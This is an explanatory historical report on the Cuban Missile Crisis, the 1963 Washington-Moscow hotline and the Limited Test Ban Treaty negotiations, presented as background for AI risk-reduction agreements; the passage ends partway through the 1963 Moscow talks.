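# The Cuban Missile Crisis and the narrow agreements that follow near-catastrophes

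## What happened in October 1962, and what did it show to be dangerous?

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly placed in Cuba. It ended without war. Within a year the two governments had set up an emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Each kept sole ownership and command of its own weapons. People who work on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in this sequence of a near-disaster followed by modest agreements. In September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents, the United States and China agreed on a line for warning each other of serious ones.

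### The crisis and its settlement

In April 1961, Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. The US government kept plotting against him. In July 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Castro to put nuclear missiles on the island to deter another invasion, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Khrushchev also resented the American Jupiter nuclear missiles that had become operational in Turkey that spring.

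On 14 October a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed the launch sites. President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. The medium-range missiles could reach Washington, Dallas and Cincinnati from Cuba, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* by the nuclear historian Robert Norris (2012). The heads of the US armed forces all wanted an air strike and then an invasion. Kennedy chose a middle course and announced on television on 22 October that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade legally assumed a state of war.

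Four days later Khrushchev wrote Kennedy a long, emotional letter, preserved in the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He compared the two of them to men pulling on a knotted rope, and wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the reason for the Soviet military presence there would disappear. On 27 October a second message added the demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

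Kennedy answered the first letter and publicly ignored the second. That evening his brother Robert, the Attorney General, met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy (1962) wrote in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* that he had refused any deal over Turkey. But a sentence crossed out by hand in the typescript records that he told Dobrynin he was sure the matter could be resolved in four or five months. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The public terms gave the Soviet Union only a promise not to invade Cuba, but it had also secured the removal of the Jupiters, which left Turkey in April 1963. Both governments kept that part of the bargain secret for almost three decades.

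Castro, whom nobody had consulted, refused to let United Nations inspectors watch the missile sites being dismantled. Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until 20 November, when the Soviets agreed to remove their bombers from Cuba as well.

### Slow and unreliable messages

A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy had to translate it and cable it home. The heading of the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) shows that the State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy. By the next day Khrushchev had changed his terms, and Kennedy's advisers had two offers and no quick way to ask him which one stood.

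By the end, both leaders were bypassing their own diplomats. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance over the radio, and Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Dobrynin reported, in a cable now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, that his instructions from Moscow came an hour and a half after the broadcast. Steven Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes the two men improvising channels because the regular ones were too slow and formal for a missile crisis.

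Delays also caused misunderstandings. On 24 October Kennedy read a defiant letter from Khrushchev and concluded that Soviet ships would run the quarantine. Khrushchev had ordered them back before sending the letter, and they turned around more than 500 nautical miles from the line, according to *Document Friday* (2010), on the history blog Unredacted.

Faster communication would not have solved every problem, because it could also have carried false assurances. Weeks before the crisis, Dobrynin had assured Robert Kennedy in person that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba and would be none. Kennedy confronted him about that exchange on 23 October and described it in the *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962).

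### Forces that neither leader controlled

The worst moments came on 27 October, and neither leader had ordered any of them.

Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for the Caribbean at the start of October, each with a nuclear torpedo on board. *Too Close for Comfort*, by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues (2014), gives three nuclear torpedoes per boat, but a Soviet planning document from September 1962 supports one. American destroyers hunted the submarines with practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal a submarine to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but nobody in Moscow told the submarine crews.

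One of the Soviet submarines, B-59, surfaced that night with exhausted batteries, surrounded by American ships and aircraft. Planes passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights blinded the men on the conning tower, and gunners fired past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down, and during the brief delay Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

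That is the fullest account, and it comes from the captain of a different submarine, interviewed fifty years later. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified documents, published the interview in 2022. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, avoided the word "nuclear" and spoke only hypothetically about what a captain might have done. Vadim Orlov, another officer on board, placed Savitsky's outburst before the boat surfaced. In his version, also from the National Security Archive, the captain consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and then decided to surface. Lewis and colleagues add that a launch from B-59 needed the consent of three senior officers. It is therefore uncertain how close Savitsky came to a launch. It is better established that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon, that its captain believed he was under attack, and that he had no contact with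 Moscow.

Earlier that day a Soviet missile had brought down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not ordered the shootdown. Four days before, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any site that shot down an American plane, but Kennedy now held back, which infuriated his military. That evening Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that if "the Cubans" were shooting at American planes, the Americans would shoot back. The crew that fired the missile was in fact Soviet, and an attack on the site would have killed Soviet soldiers.

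A second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace while Captain Charles Maultsby was collecting air samples near the North Pole to study fallout from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights had interfered with his navigation by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to bring him home. Because of the heightened alert, the F-102s carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles that a pilot could physically fire on his own. The Soviet and American fighters never met. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that an intruding aircraft "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber" at such a moment.

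American planners least understood the danger in Cuba itself. Nearly 100 of the nuclear warheads there were for short-range weapons that could destroy an invasion fleet or a beachhead, and Washington did not know they had arrived. Norris reports that the Soviet general on the island was at first authorized to use them if the Americans landed and he lost touch with Moscow, and that Khrushchev withdrew this authority after Kennedy's speech of 22 October. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev had ever granted it. Either way, the invasion that the US military recommended would have faced nuclear-armed troops under extreme pressure.

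Much of this was hidden at the time. American officials learned of the short-range warheads in 1992. The story of B-59 reached the Russian press in 1995 but was not widely debated until 2002. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that a Pentagon study, written about two weeks after the crisis ended, treated it as "a controlled conflict" that American firmness had won. The study's drafters knew nothing of the submarine or of the trade over Turkey. Every participant, however, had experienced how slowly messages travelled.

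### The arsenals

Even if every message had arrived at once and every captain had stayed calm, the two states would still have had the means to destroy each other's cities. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimate the American stockpile in 1962 at more than 25,500 warheads and the Soviet one at about 3,350. Most were not ready for use, but at the peak of the crisis the United States could have launched about 3,500 on command and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500. The Soviet Union had only about 42 missiles at home that could reach the United States, which helps explain why it wanted missiles in Cuba.

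When the quarantine began, 158 Soviet warheads were in Cuba, about half of one per cent of the two sides' combined arsenals. Under the settlement, they were shipped back to the Soviet Union rather than destroyed. Kennedy had remarked on the first day of the crisis that it made no difference whether a missile flew from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. If he was right, removing the missiles ended the dispute but left the threat about the same. Kristensen and Norris think the crisis in fact contributed to a build-up of quick-reaction weapons in the years that followed.

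Norris points out that American and Soviet nuclear forces were still immature in 1962, and an alert on one side did not automatically set off an alert on the other. Once both sides had large arsenals ready to fire at short notice, sensible precautions by one could have prompted the other to take its own. He suspects that the same crisis some years later would have been harder to survive.

### How close it came

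A near-miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not, whether or not anyone noticed. A warning shot is a near-miss, or a smaller harm, that people treat as a sign of worse to come. The B-59 incident was therefore a near-miss in 1962 but could not be a warning shot until the story came out. Lewis and colleagues use a narrower category, cases where misjudgement or misperception nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. They exclude the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they think both sides were escalating on purpose.

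The odds in 1962 are still disputed. Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said one in a hundred. Douglas Dillon, who sat in the same meetings, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange. The engineer Martin Hellman, who collects these estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks that estimates from the time need revising in light of later evidence. That seems right, because Kennedy died before anyone in Washington knew about the nuclear torpedoes. The estimates also measure different things, since Kennedy was talking about war and Dillon about a nuclear exchange.

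The case for doubting that the crisis came close to nuclear war is strongest for deliberate war. Neither leader wanted one, and both backed away at the critical points. Kennedy did not bomb the missile site, and Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader on 30 October that he had been "completely aghast" when Castro urged him to fire if the Americans invaded. The leaders' restraint tells us little about the risk that a submarine commander such as Savitsky would fire without orders from Moscow.

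Hellman compares each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss that has always come up tails, meaning no nuclear war, and says it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge, as in a near miss. For B-59, he suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the torpedo would have been used, because one of two officers wanted to use it. That estimate is high, since the order never got below deck, other men would have had a say, and using one torpedo at sea would not necessarily have led to a general war.

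Yet the dispute matters less than it seems to, because even Bundy's estimate implies a high risk for a policy meant to last indefinitely. Hellman counts one crisis of this size in 66 years, a rate that would produce about fifteen in a thousand years. If each had Bundy's one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to war, the risk of at least one war in that time would be about 14 per cent. With Kennedy's lower figure, one in three, it would be over 99 per cent.

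### Four kinds of remedy

The options for rivals who want to make another such crisis less dangerous can be ranked on a four-step scale, by how much control over its own weapons each state gives up.

- Communication costs them none. The states make it easier to reach or forewarn each other, for example with a hotline.
- Partial limits forbid some weapons or activities and leave the rest free. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is one.
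- Reductions cut what the states already hold. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range.
- Pooling puts weapons or technology under joint ownership or command, so that no single state controls them alone. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic work, and nothing came of it.

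Diplomats distinguish confidence-building measures from arms control. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, reduces surprise and misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on making, testing, holding or using weapons, and includes both partial limits and reductions. Pooling goes further than either, because under arms control each state still commands whatever weapons it is allowed to keep. The "narrow agreements" in this report's title are confidence-building measures and partial limits.

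Better communication between the White House and the Kremlin would have shortened the eleven-and-a-half-hour delay in delivering Khrushchev's letter, but it would have fixed little else that was dangerous in October 1962. It would not have reached Savitsky, whose submarine could not even contact its own headquarters. Preventing a case like his required tighter command within each navy, or a partial limit such as a rule keeping nuclear torpedoes off submarines sent to face the other side's fleet. Only reducing or pooling the arsenals would have addressed the danger they posed, and either step would have required Kennedy and Khrushchev to give up some of the weapons that each believed had made the other back down.

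## How did the crisis lead to the hotline?

Diplomats had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, without success, and by the summer of 1962 both governments had included versions of it in their draft disarmament treaties. During the crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took eleven and a half hours to reach the White House. The crisis persuaded the two governments to adopt the direct line on its own, without the rest of the treaty.

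### An idea stuck inside larger plans

In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first state to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss such safeguards, but the conference recessed without reaching conclusions.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that an accident could lead to war only through the decisions governments made in response. A false alarm is dangerous because each side thinks it would gain enormously by striking first and knows that the other thinks so too. A government that could quickly tell its rival that an explosion was an accident would give the rival a reason to wait. Schelling also foresaw that if both sides had gone on high alert, whichever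 relaxed first after the alarm passed would be exposed, so they would need a fast way to negotiate standing down together.

Jess Gorkin, editor of the American Sunday magazine *Parade*, also campaigned for a direct line. The idea was put on hold because officials in both countries objected, according to *High-Stakes Hotline*, an article on the Long Island news site 27east.

Meanwhile, the idea entered the disarmament talks. In April 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva, a draft treaty outline that included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. The Soviet draft of March 1962 contained nothing similar, but in July the Soviet Union added better communication between leaders, along with exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large troop movements. Both governments had therefore proposed some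 kind of link three months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union would accept one only as part of its programme for general and complete disarmament.

### From the crisis to a working line

On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war caused by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Americans warned that a sudden, unexplained military movement during a crisis could provoke a hasty and disproportionate response. They proposed several remedies, including a direct communications link for emergencies, and said governments could adopt them separately.

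The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, dropping the condition it had set nine months earlier. Miller reports that the acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. He relies on the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. The memoir is good evidence of what Americans believed, but only indirect evidence of Soviet motives. The timing supports Willrich's account, since the proposal had hardly changed.

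Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the two countries' representatives in Geneva, signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June, and it took effect that day. The hotline opened on 30 August, ten months after the crisis. Miller calls the memorandum the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, although it limited no weapons.

On the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) called the hotline agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow. Schelling had imagined a much larger response. He wrote in 1960 that if an accident or misunderstanding sent both sides to the brink of war, they might conclude that deterrence had become permanently unstable and turn to "crash disarmament" as the alternative to a nearly inevitable war. The two sides reached the brink in 1962 but did not draw that conclusion. The Pentagon's own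 study treated the crisis as a success for American firmness.

### How the link worked

The original hotline consisted of teleprinters, machines that sent and printed typed messages, not the red telephone familiar from films. Both governments thought it unwise for leaders to speak to each other in a crisis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985). An interpreter working live could make a mistake, and a listener could take a tired or impatient voice for a threat. A written message also gave the recipient time to consult advisers.

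The annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) specifies a telegraph cable as the main circuit, running from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, handled technical coordination and served as the backup. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters so that Washington could print Russian and Moscow could print English.

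Each government sent its messages in code and prepared the tapes the other side needed to decode them. It delivered the tapes through the other side's embassy in the sender's capital. This let the rivals share a code without exposing the ciphers they used elsewhere.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon, not the White House. According to a 1985 *Los Angeles Times* report, when a presidential message arrived, the duty officer had the door locked, telephoned the White House to confirm that the message was genuine, and then sent it. To keep the system in order, the Pentagon sent a test message every even hour and Moscow replied every odd hour. Operators chose texts with no political content, such as the rules of golf or an account of Russian hairstyles in the seventeenth century. The cable still failed twice, once when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it and once because of a manhole fire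 near Baltimore.

Those weaknesses led to a series of upgrades. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps and charts and were working by 1986. Since January 2008 a dedicated computer network has carried the messages as email.

### What leaders used it for

Nearly four years passed before either leader sent a substantive message over the hotline. On 5 June 1967, as Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to urge President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel to stop the fighting. The hotline was not the only channel open, since the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had sent a message to his Soviet counterpart two and a half hours earlier, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Johnson and Kosygin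 exchanged 20 messages over the hotline in six days.

The best-documented success came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American communications ship, apparently by mistake. Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate while American and Soviet fleets were watching each other in the same waters. The Americans had warned about this kind of unexplained military movement in December 1962. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the planes were going and why. Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow who advised Johnson during the war, called this "a very successful use" that had made a big impression on the Russians, according to Davis's notes of a 1968 conversation, *Memorandum of Conversation*.

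Other exchanges went less smoothly. Johnson's first message opened "Comrade Kosygin", because American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was mocking them. On 6 June Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer an American proposal for a cease-fire and withdrawal. While Washington waited, the Soviet delegate at the United Nations agreed to a cease-fire without withdrawal, which was weaker than Moscow wanted. The hotline could not speed up Moscow's communication with its own delegate.

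The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped its operations in Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would act, including by military means, and that this could bring a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". The message was timed at 8:48 a.m. and reached Johnson at 9:05. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson sent a calm reply at 9:30. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, he also had the Sixth Fleet turn toward the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report the move. Tension eased once Israel accepted a cease-fire. Fast communication had delivered the threat and also allowed Johnson to answer it carefully.

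In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers again backed opposite sides. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to accuse Israel of breaking a cease-fire that the UN Security Council had called for the day before. The printed copy of *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) shows that it arrived at 12:36 p.m. Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes later, promising to insist that Israel respect the cease-fire, but it did not hold. On 25 October, with American forces on heightened alert, Brezhnev complained that Israeli aircraft were still bombing. He sent that letter through Ambassador Dobrynin and Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, according to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973). The hotline brought a quick reply, but it did not stop the fighting or keep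 the Americans from raising their alert.

The political scientist Eszter Simon, in *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?*, counts about 18 uses of the hotline during the Cold War. In 1984, she writes, a message from Moscow kept Washington from misreading a stray Soviet missile heading toward Hamburg. Two years later, Mikhail Gorbachev used it to send Ronald Reagan a 15-page handwritten letter, which helped build their relationship.

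In October 2016 President Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Saradzhyan (2020), in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?*, lists this as a use of the hotline, but American officials said at the time that the warning went over a different line, between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange military notifications. The message threatened consequences rather than offering reassurance, and there is no public proof that it changed what Russia did.

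### Does a hotline prevent war?

Miller argues that leaders can use a hotline to correct a misunderstanding before it leads to war, agree on limits if fighting starts, and negotiate an end to a war that neither side wanted. Ordinary channels might fail at any of these points, so he considers a hotline an inexpensive safeguard.

By the late 1960s both governments had ordinary diplomatic channels at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon (2020) propose instead that its value is symbolic. By choosing the line reserved for emergencies, a leader invites a rival to act for the moment as if they trusted each other. They expect this to work only if both sides see a crisis, the exchange stays private, and the leaders do not already trust each other personally. Their evidence comes from the wars of 1967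 and 1973. Both crises ended without a superpower war, so these cases cannot show what would have happened without a hotline.

The record also fits poorly with Eszter Simon's claim that every use of the hotline was conciliatory. Kosygin's message of 10 June 1967 was an ultimatum. Kissinger later wrote that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the line after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but Soviet troops stayed.

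A hotline can also carry lies, like the assurances about Cuba that Dobrynin gave in 1962. Fast communication can do harm when leaders act before their diplomats and intelligence services have caught up. And the equipment might not survive the war it is meant to stop. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the link could not keep working through a full nuclear exchange.

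Even with a hotline, a government may not answer. In 1971 a White House analyst recommended proposing a hotline to China and predicted that Beijing could easily accept it, but the two governments did not agree on one until 1998. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials left the US ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a separate telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said that when Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

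One common explanation is that Beijing does not want American ship and aircraft crews to feel safe near its coast. If so, a reliable hotline would remove some of the risk that China hopes will keep them away. Moscow and Washington used their hotline in 1967 because both wanted to avoid being dragged into a war by their allies. A hotline cannot create that aim, but it helps when two governments already share it.

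A hotline also does not change the forces on either side. Schelling's main remedy for accidental war was weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so that neither government had to decide in minutes. A leader with vulnerable missiles who receives a radar warning may have time to send a message but not to wait for the reply.

There is evidence that the hotline reduced the risk of a misunderstanding over the *Liberty*, and it probably did the same over the stray missile in 1984. No one can show that it prevented a war, but it cost so little that even a small reduction in risk would have justified it.

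### Why it was easy to agree

The Soviet Union paid for the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, the United States paid for the cable between Washington and London, and they split the cost of the section from London to Helsinki. Neither country gave up a weapon or changed how it commanded its forces.

The hotline also needed no inspections. A country might hide violations of an arms limit, but each government could check the hotline from its own terminal. The memorandum did not need a vote in the US Senate because Kennedy's government made it an executive agreement rather than a treaty, which would have required the approval of two-thirds of the senators. It took effect when Stelle and Tsarapkin signed it.

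Both governments had already endorsed better communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals, so the negotiators did not have to invent the idea under pressure, and neither government had to reverse its position or concede that the other had been right. The December paper gave Moscow a way to accept the link without the broader disarmament treaty.

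## Why did the test ban of 1963 cover only some tests?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground, because neither Washington nor Moscow had a reliable way to detect a small explosion deep under the other's soil. After almost five years of talks, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty instead, on 5 August 1963. It covers tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

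### From fallout to a moratorium

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and far stronger than its designers had expected. Fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion scatters, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an annotated collection of declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear states between 1953 and 1958. By 1959 fallout was turning up in American food, including milk and wheat from the northern states, according to the JFK Library. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans.

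Protests against testing spread around the world, and the American and Soviet governments both wanted credit for being willing to stop. President Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing. Soviet diplomats argued that a ban would also make it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

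In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect nearly all tests that mattered. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the moratorium held for almost three years without a treaty.

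The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists the strains on the test ban talks as doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over public opinion. The United States resumed underground tests in September 1961 and atmospheric tests the following April. On 30 October 1961 the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The American series in the Pacific continued through the missile crisis and ended on 3 November 1962, six days after Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

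### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A test in the open air is hard to hide. It sends out sound waves and a radio pulse, and aircraft can collect its debris, as Maultsby's U-2 was doing near the North Pole. American acoustic sensors detected the Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost immediately. A well-buried test keeps its debris underground, so distant observers must rely almost entirely on seismic waves to detect it.

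Seismographs record the waves that both explosions and earthquakes send through rock. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station should record a push first. An earthquake usually happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Analysts can tell the two apart by comparing many stations when the event is large, but when it is small, the constant background trembling of the ground hides the first movement.

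Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so the number of ambiguous signals rises steeply as the size of the explosion falls. The Geneva experts had expected their network to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests that autumn seemed to show that this was too optimistic. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that instruments alone would leave many more earthquakes unexplained. The Soviets, who had accepted the experts' report as the basis for the talks, refused to reopen it. Burr and Montford's documents show that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

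Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling its underground tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity would pass much less energy into the surrounding rock. Muffling a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, which many officials thought impractical. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that a 100-kiloton test might in theory look like one of half a kiloton, and that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 earthquakes of that size every year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

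The proposed remedy was on-site inspection, in which a team would travel to the source of an unexplained signal, look for signs of digging and drill for radioactive material. But Harold Brown, scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success. Supporters answered that inspections only had to make a potential cheat fear being caught.

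The Soviets saw foreign teams with drilling equipment as spies. Llewellyn Thompson, then ambassador in Moscow, reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the State Department. Khrushchev had exaggerated how many missiles he had, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion was reasonable, since Eisenhower had said in 1959 that getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union was one of the attractions of a treaty.

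### Three inspections or seven

The simplest way round the problem was to leave underground tests out. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested this in January 1959, but the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, feared that the United States would take the blame for abandoning a full ban. Eisenhower nevertheless offered an atmospheric ban that April, which Khrushchev rejected. Khrushchev also rejected the one that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered in September 1961, and the complete draft treaty they proposed on 27 August 1962.

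In November 1961 the Soviets countered with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, along with an indefinite halt to underground testing without inspections. The Americans refused because this would have bound them without letting them check Soviet compliance. Khrushchev probably objected to allowing underground tests because the Americans led in weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the president in the summer of 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

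The negotiators kept returning to the number of inspections. They came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960, when both sides accepted a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which they would halt temporarily. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May, but the Soviets shot down an American U-2 two weeks before it and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted about 20. The Soviets withdrew their offer late in 1961.

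After the missile crisis, Khrushchev returned to the old figure of two or three inspections a year. He wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that the end of the crisis had made it possible to "solve a far simpler question", a ban on tests, and he accepted that number because he thought it was an American offer. On 30 October Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had talked privately with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who reported that Dean would settle for two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no American record of the conversation exists. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, corrected the figure and pointed out that eight to ten was already a large reduction.

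Talks in New York in January 1963 made no progress. Kennedy had privately authorised his representative to settle for five inspections a year, but the Soviets would not go above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". By April the Western figure was seven, according to the joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The two leaders proposed a quota covering several years, which either side could use more flexibly. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of 26 April in Papers Past, gave the rumoured quota as 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

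Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that the quotas of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from seismology, and some arithmetic supports him. In 1960 American officials expected about 100 unexplained shocks a year in the Soviet Union above the size they hoped to police. If the Soviets had hidden five tests among those 100, and inspectors had chosen sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one, three inspections would have had about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven about a 31 per cent chance. Good intelligence, or fewer earthquakes than the Americans had assumed, would have raised those chances, and the difficulty of finding evidence on the ground would have lowered them. On these assumptions a cheat would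 probably have escaped under either quota, but would have run a serious risk.

The two sides also disagreed about who would run the inspections, how large an area a team could search, and whether to settle these questions before agreeing on the number of inspections. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough for a deal. Kennedy also had little room to compromise at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told McNamara in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead, and conservatives in the Senate thought seven inspections were too few.

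### Harriman's twelve days in Moscow

Kennedy and Macmillan had offered in their April letter to send senior envoys to Moscow. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, was meanwhile meeting Khrushchev privately to help the two governments get past the quarrel over numbers. Kennedy used some of Cousins's language in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The Soviet government broadcast the whole speech in translation. According to the State Department, Khrushchev later called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

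In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev accused the West of wanting inspections to gather intelligence. He proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary. He wanted to accompany it with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

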